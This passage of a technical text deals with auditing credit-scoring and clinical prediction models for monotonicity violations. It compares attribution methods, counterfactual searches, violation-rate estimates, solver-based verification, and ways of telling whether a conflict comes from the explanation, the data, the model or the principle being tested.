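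In *Can I Trust the Explanations?*, Chen examines whether a model that obeys monotonicity rules will also receive explanations that obey them. The paper compares two attribution methods that use a single baseline. One is the baseline Shapley value, which is the calculation behind the last table. The other, Integrated Gradients, follows a straight line from the baseline b to the applicant x. It multiplies each feature's average slope along that line by the distance the feature moves:

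IGⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (b + t(x − b)) dt

Chen tests both methods against four axioms, three of them new. Each axiom is a property that the attributions should have whenever the model satisfies the corresponding rule.

| Axiom | What the attributions must do | Baseline Shapley | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand individual monotonicity | Raising a feature never reduces its share | Yes | No |
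| Average individual monotonicity | A feature above its baseline never gets a negative share | Yes | Yes |
| Average weak pairwise monotonicity | When two features have equal values, the more serious one gets at least as much per unit | Yes | Yes |
| Average strong pairwise monotonicity | The more serious feature gets at least as much per unit at any values above the baseline | No | Yes |

The weak pairwise result holds only if the baseline gives both features the same value. For example, if a university's baseline is its already admitted students, who are all strong in maths, verbal skill may appear to matter more than maths even when the admission model gives maths more weight.

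Integrated Gradients fails the first axiom for the function f = x₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂), with a baseline of zero and x₂ fixed at 1. When x₁ goes from 1 to 3, f rises from 0.50 to 0.75, but the Integrated Gradients share of x₁ falls from 0.25 to about 0.19 because changing x₁ also changes the line along which the method averages the slopes. The baseline Shapley share of x₁ rises from 0.25 to 0.375 for the same change.

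Chen's example for the last axiom is f = log(1 + 10x₁ + 9x₂), where x₁ counts the more serious events, x₂ counts the lesser ones, and each further event adds less. With four serious events and one lesser event, the baseline Shapley shares are about 2.7 for the serious events together and 1.3 for the lesser one. Each serious event therefore gets only about 0.7, so the lesser event looks worse. This happens because the lesser event gets full credit for the steep first step in half the orderings, whereas the four serious events always share their total. Integrated Gradients ranks the events correctly, giving about 0.8 to each serious event and 0.7 to the lesser one.

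These results also work in reverse, so if a method satisfies an axiom but its attributions lack the property, the model must break the rule. The share of −0.04 in the last section is an example, because it compares a person who has a late payment with one who does not. An ordinary SHAP value doesn't prove a violation when the background records include people with more late payments than the applicant.

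Chen tried both methods on a neural network trained on the Give Me Some Credit data, with an AUC of about 0.80. One borrower had three debts at least 90 days late, one 60 to 89 days late and one 30 to 59 days late. Integrated Gradients gave the debts at least 90 days late a smaller average share than the debt 60 to 89 days late, which proved that the network broke the strong pairwise rule. The baseline Shapley values showed a similar pattern, but this did not prove a violation, because they also wrongly suggested one in a second model that enforced the rule, for a borrower with two debts over 90 days late and one 60 to 89 days late.

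Chen then added another debt 30 to 59 days late to the first borrower's record. The predicted probability of default fell by 0.015, which clearly violates monotonicity. Both methods still gave these debts a positive share. The baseline Shapley share rose, while the Integrated Gradients share fell, but an Integrated Gradients share can fall even when a model is monotone. Of these checks, only comparing the network's predictions for the two records established the violation.

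Integrated Gradients also needs a differentiable model, which rules out ordinary decision trees, and it evaluates the model at impossible inputs, such as one and a half late payments. *Shapley in Context* (2026) extends the individual axioms from credit scoring to financial text, where "strong" should receive a larger positive share than "stable".

### Correlated features and unrealistic inputs

When two features carry similar information, a model can rely on either, and a small change in training may switch it from one to the other. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, give the example of a credit model that includes both income and debt-to-income ratio. Over 20 retrainings that differ only in the random seed, SHAP can rank each of them first about half the time. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging SHAP importance over at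 least 25 models reduces the reversals to under 1%, but reports interchangeable features as tied. This gives a more stable ranking, but a lender that deploys one model still has to find that model's conflicts with domain knowledge.

Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 boosted-tree models on the Taiwanese data with different random seeds. The AUC varied only from 0.774 to 0.781. The credit limit ranked first in 96 of the models, and the rarest late-payment categories stayed near the bottom. But one indicator of revolving credit took 25 different ranks, between 15th and 61st out of 79. A modeller who inspects only the top 20 features could examine that indicator in one model and skip it in another.

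Correlation also affects how SHAP fills in the features it treats as unknown. If it draws them independently, it creates impossible combinations of values. In an experiment in *RelShap* (2026), a person's life stage depended entirely on their age, but 31.8% of the combinations that Kernel SHAP evaluated broke this relation, such as a 35-year-old whose life stage was "older". The model used only age on possible inputs, but as its response to impossible inputs grew, Kernel SHAP attributed more of the prediction to life stage. Partial dependence and ICE plots can mislead in the same way, since a curve may fall only at impossible inputs.

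One remedy is to replace related features together. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* does this with six blocks of features, which takes 64 model runs for each reference applicant. Replacing a whole block at once preserves the relations among its features, but combinations across blocks may still be implausible.

Another remedy, conditional SHAP, fills in the unknown features with values typical of people who share the known ones. It can give credit to a feature that the model never uses, as *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) proves. Suppose a model uses only utilisation, although the data also include income. The average predicted risk is 10% overall and 6% among high earners, who tend to have low utilisation. With these two features, conditional SHAP assigns a high earner's income half the difference,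 or −2 percentage points. In a portfolio with the same overall average but where high earners borrow more and average 12%, income would get +1 point, so neither value shows how the model treats income.

### Language models as readers of plots

Written rules miss any conflict that nobody anticipated, so researchers have also used language models to look for surprising patterns in a model's curves. In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the curves of an additive model of pneumonia deaths as lists of numbers, one curve at a time. GPT-4 flagged that the estimated risk fell at very high heart rates and at high creatinine levels, a sign of poor kidney function. It also flagged physically impossible negative values for albumin, a blood protein.

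The same experiments exposed two weaknesses. The older GPT-3.5 listed five surprises in a pneumonia model without having been shown the model. Answers also changed when the researchers moved a whole curve up or down, even though this does not change its shape.

Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024), in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, measured how accurately GPT-4 read effect curves. It correctly labelled 11 of 12 monotone curves as monotone, but gave the same label to 9 of 50 non-monotone curves, most of which had only slight dips. A few lines of code can check monotonicity without error, so a language model is more useful for identifying patterns that would surprise a specialist.

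More recent systems can run tests instead of reading plots. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, planted one flaw in each of 24 models of stroke outcomes and mixed in eight clean models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could send inputs to each model but see only its predictions. It audited every model three times and found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on flawed models, listing it first in 68. The only flaw it missed was the smallest of eight reversed risk factors. A script written for the purpose found all 24 flaws, but its writers knew which kinds to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors. The prompt also told GPT-6 Astra which kinds of problem to report, so the experiment does not show how well it would find an unexpected kind.

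False alarms were the larger problem. Of the 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed, and the clean models received more reports than the flawed ones. Most of the failed reports described real but small steps in tree-based models, while 15% of all checkable reports described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model. Some of the failures came from the check itself, which tested a feature's direction by its average effect. Of the 91 direction reports that failed, 29 were true for at least 5% of patients. Under a rule that must hold for every patient, those 29 would be violations, as is the falling curve in the four-cell example.

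### An order of inspection

For a model with dozens of features, it is safest to test the written rules first, then use explanations to look for conflicts the rules don't cover.

1. Test every feature that has a rule, however low its SHAP importance. For each record, move the feature one observed step in the riskier direction, update any features calculated from it, and check whether the predicted risk falls. With 40 such features and 10,000 records, this takes about 400,000 predictions. Then run the pairwise tests on the same records.

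2. For each rule, record how many people the violations affect, the size of the largest fall and the two inputs that produced it. Choose a minimum size beforehand, because boosted trees move in steps and can produce many tiny falls.

3. Draw ICE curves for the rules with the most or largest violations, and colour them by one other feature at a time. In the four-cell example, colouring by utilisation separates the falling curve from the rising one at once. Accumulated local effects can show whether an average dip remains when only nearby records count, but a flat or rising curve does not cancel a violation that the model has already shown.

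4. Add plausible combinations that the data lack, such as the borrower with one debt in each stage of lateness.

5. Turn to the features without rules. The method in *Automated Dependence Plots* (2019) selects the plots that depart most from an expected property, such as monotonicity or a straight line, which saves looking through all of them. A language model can suggest further oddities. Write each suggestion as a rule and test it as in the first step before asking a specialist to look at it.

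6. Use SHAP values last, on individual decisions such as refusals close to the cutoff. If a share has an unexpected sign, change only that feature in the application and run the model again. If the risk moves as the rule requires, try the same change on applicants with different values of the other features before dropping the matter. Counterfactual explanations can supply more pairs to test.

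## Finding conflicts with counterfactual explanations

Each counterfactual explanation gives developers a pair of similar applications with opposite decisions to test. They can find such pairs with the searches that lenders use to advise refused applicants, but an audit needs different search settings.

### The search problem

Russell (2019), in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations*, gives the standard form of the search. For a lender that refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above a cutoff t, it becomes

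minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≤ t

Here x is the refused application, x′ is the changed one, and f is the model's estimate of risk. The condition f(x′) ≤ t means that the lender would approve x′. The distance d adds up the changes, after dividing each by how much the feature usually varies:

d(x, x′) = Σⱼ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| / MADⱼ

MADⱼ is the median absolute deviation of feature j, the typical distance between a record's value and the median. If it is 20 percentage points for credit utilisation and one payment for late payments, cutting utilisation by 20 points counts as much as removing one late payment. This distance measure tends to produce counterfactuals that change only a few features, which makes them easier to understand. For yes-or-no features the median absolute deviation is zero, so Russell uses a scaled standard deviation instead.

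An older version of the search replaces the condition with a penalty, λ(f(x′) − c)², where c is the desired output and λ controls how strictly the output must match it. Developers can then use gradients to run the search on a neural network, but it may stop before it finds the closest solution. Russell keeps the condition and uses an integer-programming solver, which finds the closest solution exactly but requires a linear model.

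### Reading a single counterfactual

In the four-cell example from the last section, suppose that the lender refuses anyone with an estimated risk above 0.37. It then refuses only applicants with high utilisation and no late payment, whose estimated risk is 0.40. Either of two changes would get them approved. Lowering utilisation would reduce the estimate to 0.10, and adding a late payment would reduce it to 0.36. The second change exposes a violation, because the two applications differ only in the late payment, and the one that should be riskier gets the lower estimate. The same fault appears if we start with an approved applicant who has high utilisation and a late payment, because they would have been refused if they had paid on time.

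The result depends on the cutoff. At 0.35, the lender refuses everyone with high utilisation, so a missed payment no longer changes the decision, and the search returns only the sensible advice. The model still violates the rule for the same people. An audit should try several cutoffs, or drop the cutoff and look for any riskier value that lowers the estimated risk.

Even a clear violation does not show which decision is wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that a conflict between an explanation and a correct rule proves only that the model makes an error somewhere near the applicant. In the example, if a late payment never lowers the risk, the lender cannot be right both to refuse at 0.40 and to approve at 0.36. But the estimate of 0.40 for the refused applicant may well be correct, and the estimate of 0.36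 wrong.

The evidence is weaker when several features change at once. Suppose a search returns a counterfactual in which the refused applicant lowers their utilisation and also misses a payment. The combined change works because it reduces the risk from 0.40 to 0.30, but the whole reduction comes from the lower utilisation. The developer can check this by undoing the missed payment and running the model again. The risk is then 0.10, so the missed payment raised it, and these two low-utilisation applications do not violate the rule.

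An exact search would not return such advice, because leaving out the missed payment gives a closer solution that also works. If an exact solution does include a risky change, undoing that change gives an application closer to the original. The lender must refuse this application, or the search would have chosen it. The refused application and the approved solution differ only in that one feature, and together they are a violation. This argument holds only if the distance counts every change and the application with the change undone is a permitted input. Freiesleben and colleagues note that most methods return a close counterfactual instead of the closest one, so the extra model run is worthwhile in practice.

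### Examples from credit data

Sokol and Flach (2019), in *Counterfactual Explanations of Machine Learning Predictions*, trained a decision tree on the German Credit data and generated all the counterfactuals for selected applicants. The tree refused one applicant a loan of £836, but would have approved a loan of up to £663 or one between £883 and £1,285. Only the loan amount changes, so the second range violates the rule that a larger loan must not lower the risk. The tree would have approved another applicant, who had modest savings, if they had more than £100 in savings or no savings account at all.

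Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, compared three methods for finding changes to a borrower's record that would reverse a refusal. Two look for the smallest change, and the third stays close to real records of creditworthy people. In the Give Me Some Credit data, one refused borrower had been 30–59 days late three times and more than 90 days late four times, but never 60–89 days late. One of the smallest-change methods lowered the 30–59 day count by one but raised the 60–89 day count to two. The other raised the 60–89 day count to an impossible 0.25. The third method set all three counts to zero.

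Pawelczyk and colleagues treat the odd advice as a weakness of the smallest-change methods, but it also gives a developer a reason to inspect the model. The advice to make two more late payments came from a method that works only with linear models, which give each feature one weight. If approval required those late payments, their weight must have the wrong sign, which the developer can check by reading it.

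FICO requires certain features in its home-equity data to have monotonic effects. For example, a more recent missed payment must not make approval more likely. Russell points out that if an applicant could get approved by having missed a payment 7 months ago instead of 15, that would be direct evidence of a violation. The logistic regression that Russell trained on this data broke none of the rules mentioned. This test is fairly easy for a logistic regression to pass, because the model has one weight for the whole ordinary range of a feature, so its predictions cannot change direction within that range. The predictions of boosted trees can, and Koklev found dips as repayment status worsened in an unconstrained model of the Taiwanese data.

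### Switching off the filters

Lenders usually restrict counterfactual searches so that applicants can follow the advice. They fix features such as age, let others change only in a helpful direction, and require the result to resemble real records. Each restriction can hide a violation. In the four-cell example, a filter that forbids advice to miss a payment leaves only the advice to lower utilisation. In the Give Me Some Credit example, keeping counterfactuals close to the records of creditworthy people produced the most sensible advice but revealed no fault.

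*A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) goes further in the same direction. It makes resilience to monotonicity violations part of the search, because someone advised to earn £50,000 would expect a higher salary to work too. It leaves the model unconstrained, since constraints might reduce the model's accuracy. Avoiding fragile advice helps applicants, but it also steers the search away from the faults that an auditor wants to find.

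An auditor can instead look for fragile counterfactuals by moving each one further in the safe direction. If an applicant would be approved with savings of 100 marks but rejected with 500, those two applications violate the rule for savings. Günther and colleagues propose explanation cards that would reveal this, because the cards include how far a counterfactual can move before it stops working. Their example card, for a decision tree trained on German credit records, contains advice to save 100 marks and a warning, which a credit officer would probably want explained, that the advice may fail if the applicant opens a checking account.

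The distance measure used to find counterfactuals can also hide conflicts. Russell reanalysed data on law students, only 6% of whom were black. An earlier method had penalised changes of race so heavily that its counterfactuals revealed the model's racial bias only for black students. Russell's method generates several different counterfactuals per person, which revealed the bias for white students too. Two students with above-average predictions would have received below-average ones if they had been black. To test a rule that a feature must have no influence, the auditor should force a change in that feature rather than rely on the search to include one.

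Restrictions that keep an input meaningful should remain because they prevent false alarms. For example, the earlier method sometimes gave race a value of −0.7, and in the FICO data, −9 is a code for a missing credit record, not a number of months. Restrictions that keep advice attractive or practical, however, can hide real faults.

### The violation rate

Counterfactuals find individual violations, but the developer also needs to know how common they are. The violation rate is the share of tested inputs at which the model breaks a rule. For a feature a that must never lower the risk, it is

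V = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[ f(aᵢ + δ, rᵢ) < f(aᵢ, rᵢ) − τ ]

N is the number of records in which the feature can still rise, δ is the size of the step, and τ is the smallest fall that counts. The expression 1[…] equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Abbas and colleagues reported rates of this kind, as percentages, for their bladder-cancer model.

In the four-cell example, the test applies to the records without a late payment. The risk falls by 0.04 for those with high utilisation, so the violation rate is 50% if the tolerance τ is zero and 0% if τ is 0.05. A violation rate therefore means little unless the developer also reports the tolerance, the step and the set of inputs.

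Alif and Afrin show how much the tolerance matters on real data. Their ordinary neural networks for German Credit broke a rule about loan size or duration on about 7% of the permitted range of inputs. Counting only slopes steeper than 0.1 log odds per standard deviation reduced this to 0.4%. On data about reoffending, the same threshold reduced the rate from 87% to 46%, so most of those violations were not tiny.

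### Random tests and solvers

The simplest systematic search draws inputs at random, makes the riskier change and compares the two predictions. If N independent tests find no violation, the violation rate is, with 95% confidence, at most

1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

For 2,000 tests, the limit is 0.15%. If the test inputs are a random sample of a lender's applicants, up to 1,500 in every million could still be affected. The limit applies only to inputs drawn in the same way, and only if the developer did not use the sample to train or choose the model.

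A search that concentrates on suspicious regions finds more. Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, compared three methods on 90 models, made by training nine algorithms on ten datasets. A standard random testing tool found violations in 42 models. A second method, which spread its test pairs more evenly over the possible inputs, found them in 58. Sharma and Wehrheim's own method found them in 68, in four steps:

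1. Train a single decision tree to imitate the model.
2. Ask a solver for two inputs that break the rule in the tree. A solver is a program that either finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions or proves that none exist.
3. Run the original model on the two inputs. If it breaks the rule too, the search has succeeded.
4. If not, add the model's predictions for those inputs to the tree's training data and try again.

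This method also found violations that both random methods missed, in two models whose training algorithm was supposed to prevent them. But it failed on nine models in which random testing found violations. Those nine models came from datasets that were hard to learn, and the trees probably imitated the models poorly. Even if the solver proves that the imitation tree obeys a rule, the original model may still break it.

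Applying the solver to the model itself avoids this problem. The developer describes two applications that are identical except for late payments, and asks the solver for a case in which the one with more late payments gets the lower risk. Any case it finds is a violation. If it proves that no such case exists, the model follows the rule for every permitted input. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) describes such a proof for a model of ground movement in earthquakes. Checking the whole model directly took 480 seconds. Checking each of its 100 trees separately took less than a second per tree, and was sufficient because if no tree's output falls as the tested input increases, their sum cannot fall either. A tree that breaks the rule shows where to look for a violation but doesn't prove that the model has one, because another tree's output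 may rise by more than that tree's output falls.

Exact checks become difficult as models grow. An input follows one path through each tree, and *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) calculates that B trees of depth d have 2^(d·B) combinations of paths. For 100 trees of depth three, that is a 91-digit number, although many of the combinations are impossible and a good method can skip them. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019) examines the related problem of finding how small a change to an input can flip a decision. Solving this exactly for a single tree takes time proportional to the tree's size, but the problem is NP-complete for an ensemble, so no known method is fast in every case.

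Neural networks have the same difficulty. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) finds that checking an arbitrary trained network for monotonicity is co-NP-complete, as hard as certifying that small input changes cannot flip its decisions. Confirming that a given pair of inputs violates monotonicity is quick, but proving that no such pair exists can take impractically long.

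In Alif and Afrin's experiments, random sampling put the violation rate of their best penalty-trained networks at no more than 0.19% of the permitted range, with 95% confidence for each network. Searching around the worst sampled points for steeper falls then found genuine violations for 63% of the rules they checked. An exact method could not settle the remaining rules within 30 seconds each, so the inputs it did not finish checking could still contain violations.

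Developers may also want to count all the regions where a model is faulty. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that divides the possible inputs of a tree ensemble into regions and counts those where changing a few chosen features can flip the decision. If a feature must have no influence, every such region contains a violation. A change in late payments, however, often should flip the decision, so the developer would also have to check the direction of the flip.

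### Summaries for groups

A developer with thousands of counterfactuals can count, for each rule, how many contain a change in the risky direction. Counting works better than averaging because averaging can hide violations, as it does in a partial dependence plot.

Pawelczyk and colleagues plotted the late-payment counts that different methods recommended to refused borrowers in the Give Me Some Credit data. Correctly approved borrowers mostly had no late payments. For payments 60–89 days late, one smallest-change method's recommendations differed greatly from the approved borrowers' records, while those of the method based on real records matched them closely. Such plots can show that a strange recommendation is part of a wider pattern, but the developer still has to undo the risky changes one at a time, as with a single applicant.

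Users can also ask about a whole profile at once. State, Ruggieri and Turini (2023), in *Reason to explain*, built a tool that lets users leave some features open or restrict them to a range. In an example dialogue, a refused 35-year-old learns that being ten years older would lead to approval. The user then asks about everyone with the same profile aged 35 or under, and learns that the model always refuses them. This answer covers the whole profile because the tool uses a solver on a decision tree. If the tree only imitates another model, the answer is again only as reliable as the imitation. A search that kept age fixed, as lenders' searches usually do, would not have led the user to ask about age.

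### False alarms from impossible inputs

Removing filters makes the search more likely to return an application that nobody could submit. In one of Russell's FICO examples, a refused applicant had made four credit inquiries in the past six months, none of them in the last seven days. Along with two other changes, one counterfactual raised the count that excludes the last seven days from 4 to 13. It left the six-month total at 4, which is impossible because that total includes all 13 inquiries.

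The two counts overlap, so a linear model can give one of them a favourable weight and the other an unfavourable one. The counterfactual alone therefore doesn't show that the model favours people who apply for credit more often, though a credit officer might read it that way. A fair test is to raise both counts together and check whether the predicted risk falls.

Unusual values are a separate problem. When Alif and Afrin limited each numeric range to its 1st–99th percentiles, their ordinary networks still broke rules on 4% to 85% of the remaining inputs, depending on the dataset. This removes extreme values but not impossible combinations, since two inquiry counts can each be typical and still contradict each other.

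Developers should hesitate to dismiss a violation just because the data contain no similar case. In an earlier example, the training data included no borrower with one debt in each stage of lateness, but such a person could easily apply for a loan. It helps to record whether an input is impossible, outside the usual range or only unseen, and to discard violations only when the input is impossible.

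### Equally accurate models

Several models can fit the same data about equally well and still produce different decisions for the same applicant. Researchers call such a group a Rashomon set. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines it as all the models of a given type whose error is within a chosen tolerance of a reference model's. In an example from *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026), one model rejects a loan that an equally accurate model would approve, which may give the applicant grounds to question the decision.

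Counterfactuals vary in the same way. A research overview, *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), reports that counterfactuals from one model in such a set often fail on the others. When Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this on two credit datasets, counterfactuals based on real records also worked on other models more often than smallest-change counterfactuals did in nearly every comparison.

An audit needs to test the exact model that the lender will use, and repeat the tests after every retraining because the new model may have violations that the previous one did not. A violation in the tested model counts even if similar models do not share it.

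Disagreement between models also gives some evidence about whether an individual decision is wrong, which a violation alone does not. Suppose a lender trains 20 models by the same process, varying only arbitrary choices, and 14 refuse an applicant while six approve. Only one decision is right for the applicant's true risk, so at least six models are wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues use this reasoning to estimate the minimum chance that a model picked at random from the process is wrong, which here is 30%. The estimate assumes that the applicant's data are correct.

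### Models built to mislead

A model's owner may want an audit to come out well, and *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) showed that an owner can train a model so that common counterfactual searches mislead the auditor. Many searches improve a candidate step by step and stop when no small change helps, even if a counterfactual much closer to the original record exists. The manipulation exploited this. When the searches started from real records, a better decision looked about equally hard for two groups to obtain. After a slight change to one group's records, the same searches found much easier routes for its members.

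In tests on loan and crime data, these hidden routes were up to 20 times easier, and the models' accuracy hardly changed. Slack and colleagues studied fairness between groups rather than monotonicity, but a search that stops early could miss a rule violation for the same reason. They found that adding noise to the starting point, searching over fewer features and using a simpler model all made the explanations more robust.

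Direct pair tests are less vulnerable to this manipulation because they compare two predictions and do not depend on the path a search takes. The auditor should choose the test inputs, keep them from the model's owner until the model is final, and run them on the version that will make the decisions. An owner could still hide violations among rare inputs that a random sample is likely to miss, so a model from an untrusted source also needs a solver check where one is feasible.

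## Deciding whether the explanation, the data, the model or the intuition is wrong

A conflict between a model and a domain principle can come from the explanation, the data, how the model learned from the data, or the principle itself. The modeller should suspect the principle last, because a coding error or a biased sample can make almost any sound principle look false.

### Confirming the conflict

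The modeller first checks whether the conflict appears in the model's own outputs. If the predicted risk falls when a late payment is added to an application and nothing else changes, the model breaks the rule and the explanation is not the source of the conflict. If the risk never falls, for this applicant or for others, the conflict probably came from the baseline or from unrealistic inputs, and the model may not need correcting.

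*InstaSHAP* (2025) offers a way to check whether SHAP suits a dataset, which is to train an additive model on the same data. If the additive model easily matches the black-box model's accuracy or predictions, SHAP values are generally trustworthy for that dataset. If it cannot, the features probably interact in ways that a single SHAP value per feature does not express. Matching predictions is the better test for an audit, because two equally accurate models can still give the same applicant different predictions.

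### Missing values and coding errors

The next thing to check is what the recorded numbers mean. In the pneumonia data, a breathing rate of zero went with a low risk of death. Caruana and colleagues explain that the dataset used zero for anything staff had not measured or had assumed to be normal. Heart rate was zero for 91% of patients, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, a range that includes every normal value. The low risk at a breathing rate of zero therefore made sense for these records, but the model would give the same low estimate to a patient who had stopped breathing.

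To test for this kind of error, the modeller counts the records with exactly the value at which the prediction seems wrong, and looks that value up in the data's documentation. They then refit the model with a separate code for missing values and see whether the conflict disappears. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana advises against filling in missing values before the first fit. A filled-in average is hard to find later because it looks like an ordinary value.

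### Sparse data and quirks of the learning method

Some conflicts are caused by noise. In the pneumonia model, the estimated risk rose steeply with age until the late 80s, levelled off, then fell above age 100. Caruana and colleagues had fitted the model on 100 resampled versions of the data and used the variation among the results to draw error bars around the curve. Few patients were 95 or older, and the error bars between ages 90 and 106 were wide enough for a flat line to fit inside them. The researchers concluded that the fall was probably mild overfitting, though they also mentioned "successful agers", people with rare genetic traits that help them survive into old age.

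The same curve jumped at age 86, where the bars were also wide. Caruana and colleagues suggested checking this jump by training on another sample or on different subsamples. A modeller can check any violation in a similar way by refitting the model on 100 resampled training sets and counting how often the predicted risk still falls for the same pair of inputs. Chance could easily explain a fall in 55 of them, but is unlikely to explain a fall in 98.

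However, resampling does not detect bias. The asthma effect would probably persist, because asthmatic inpatients really did die less often. The learning method can also create or hide a pattern, so it is worth refitting with a different algorithm too. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020), one algorithm for fitting additive models led to a different conclusion than two others about whether the same data contained racial bias. If only one algorithm produces the violation, the fault is more likely to be in the model than in the data.

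### Applicants whom the lender refused

A lender only learns whether someone defaults if it lends to them, so the effect of a feature can appear reversed in the lender's data. Suppose loan officers can see whether an applicant has a good reference from an employer, but the dataset doesn't record it. Half of the applicants with a missed payment have a good reference, and so do half of those without. The officers approve everyone without a missed payment, but approve people with a missed payment only if they have a good reference. The table shows, with invented figures, how many in each group would default.

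| | Good reference | No good reference | All applicants | Approved applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 4% | 12% | 8% | 8% |
| Missed payment | 6% | 20% | 13% | 6% |

A missed payment raises the default rate from 8% to 13% among all applicants, but appears to lower it from 8% to 6% among approved applicants. A model that fits the approved loans well will therefore contradict the rule that missed payments increase risk, and collecting more approved loans will not help.

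The modeller can look for this problem by comparing approval rates across the feature's values. A large gap, such as the one here between 100% and 50%, means that the approved borrowers may differ from the refused ones in ways the data do not record. If the lender once had a looser policy, or approved some applicants at random, the modeller can refit on those loans to see whether the pattern persists. Medical data can have the same fault, and Caruana's talk attributes a curve of cancer deaths by age to selection bias.

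### Treatment that changed the outcome

Asthma seemed protective because hospitals treated asthmatic patients aggressively. Lenders also intervene in ways that change outcomes. During the pandemic, many mortgage borrowers could pause their payments, which is called forbearance. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* warns that forbearance distorted the default labels on mortgages issued in 2020 and 2021. If heavily indebted borrowers were the most likely to ask for a pause, a model trained on those loans could learn that heavy debt is safe.

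To test for a treatment effect, the modeller asks the people who handle the cases what they do differently for that group, then compares periods or places with and without that treatment. If heavy debt goes with more defaults before the pauses began but fewer while they were available, the pauses are a likely cause of the reversal.

A curve's shape can suggest what to ask about. Caruana warns that jumps at round numbers almost always come from human decisions or policies. The jump at 86 might be one of these, since Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently.

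### Variables missing from the data

The employer's reference in the table is an omitted variable. If the dataset included it, the modeller could compare only approved applicants with a good reference, and would find that a missed payment raises the default rate from 4% to 6%.

The pneumonia data probably contain a real example. Among patients with cancer, the estimated risk of death was highest for the youngest and declined with age. Caruana and colleagues suspect that the youngest patients had uncured childhood cancers, while the older ones had developed different cancers later in life. The dataset recorded only whether a patient had cancer, so the model could not distinguish between these illnesses.

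The modeller can test a suspected omitted variable by adding it to the model and refitting. If nobody has recorded it, the modeller can collect it for a sample of people and compare those who share the same value. If the conflict disappears within these groups, the omitted variable probably explains it.

### When the pattern is real

If a violation remains after all these checks, the principle may be wrong, or true only over part of the feature's range. Caruana and colleagues found such a case in a model of hospital readmission trained on 195,901 patients. A few recent outpatient visits raised the predicted risk of readmission within 30 days, as expected, but 100 to 200 visits in a year lowered it. Many patients with that many visits were on dialysis and came to the hospital once or twice a week, so they were already receiving regular care. Constraining the model so that more visits never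 lowered the predicted risk would have removed a correct prediction.

Credit has similar cases. Age is the usual example, although Koklev only mentions its U-shaped relation to default and does not measure it. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* gives several others that credit bureaus already sell to lenders as features, including the trend in a borrower's use of credit. Suppose one borrower owed $1,000, $2,000 and $4,000 in three successive months, and another owed $4,000 throughout. The second borrower owed at least as much every month, but the first borrower's debt is growing quickly, which may be a worse sign. If a model must follow the rule that more debt in any month never lowers the risk, it cannot rate the first borrower as riskier.

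Koklev's experiment with reversed rules tests the principles themselves. Across the five datasets, the intended rules lowered AUC by 0.9% on average compared with boosted trees without rules, while the reversed rules lowered it by 8.6%. On Give Me Some Credit, the figures were 0.2% and 21.2%, so those data clearly support the intended directions.

The Polish bankruptcy data support the intended rules much less. These rules lowered AUC by 2.3%, and reversing them lowered it by only about 1.6 times as much. Some of the 41 rules may contradict real patterns in the companies' finances. Koklev also suggests that so many rules may leave a model too little flexibility when it has only about 10,500 companies to learn from.

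Reversing all the rules together cannot show which one is wrong, so a modeller should also reverse them one at a time. This test is useful only after the checks for selection and treatment, because it measures how well a rule fits the recorded outcomes. In the pneumonia data, for example, the rule that asthma makes patients safer would fit better than its reverse.

### Right for an insurer, dangerous for a doctor

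A pattern can be real and still be wrong for a particular decision. Caruana's talk describes the pneumonia model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. Insurers want to forecast what will happen to patients under the care they usually receive, while doctors want to know how different care would change the outcome.

In the earlier example, 5% of asthmatic patients with pneumonia die in hospital and 15% would die at home. Suppose the figures for another group are 10% and 12%. The insurer is right to expect asthmatic inpatients to die at half the rate of inpatients from the other group. But a doctor with one free bed should give it to an asthmatic patient, because it reduces that patient's risk by ten percentage points and would reduce the other patient's by only two. A doctor who gave the bed to the patient with the higher predicted risk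 in hospital would make the wrong choice.

Caruana treats the fall in risk above age 100 in the same way. For medical use, he corrects the curve so that it never falls, but he calls the original "correct for actuarial use", meaning for an insurer's forecasts. If people who live past 100 are unusually robust, including the fall improves those forecasts. A doctor would still be unwise to consider a frail 103-year-old safer for home care than a 95-year-old. However, if the fall is overfitting, as Caruana and colleagues suspected in 2015, it does not help the insurer either. The modeller should therefore rule out noise before asking which use the pattern suits.

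The same distinction helps with the credit limits in the Taiwanese data, for which Hall and Koklev chose opposite directions. In Hall's, a larger limit can only lower the predicted risk. A bank forecasting losses on its existing accounts could reasonably use this direction, because existing limits reflect how far banks trust their customers. But a bank deciding whether to increase someone's limit should not use it, because the model would never predict a higher risk after an increase, however large.

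### Whether explanations help people find faults

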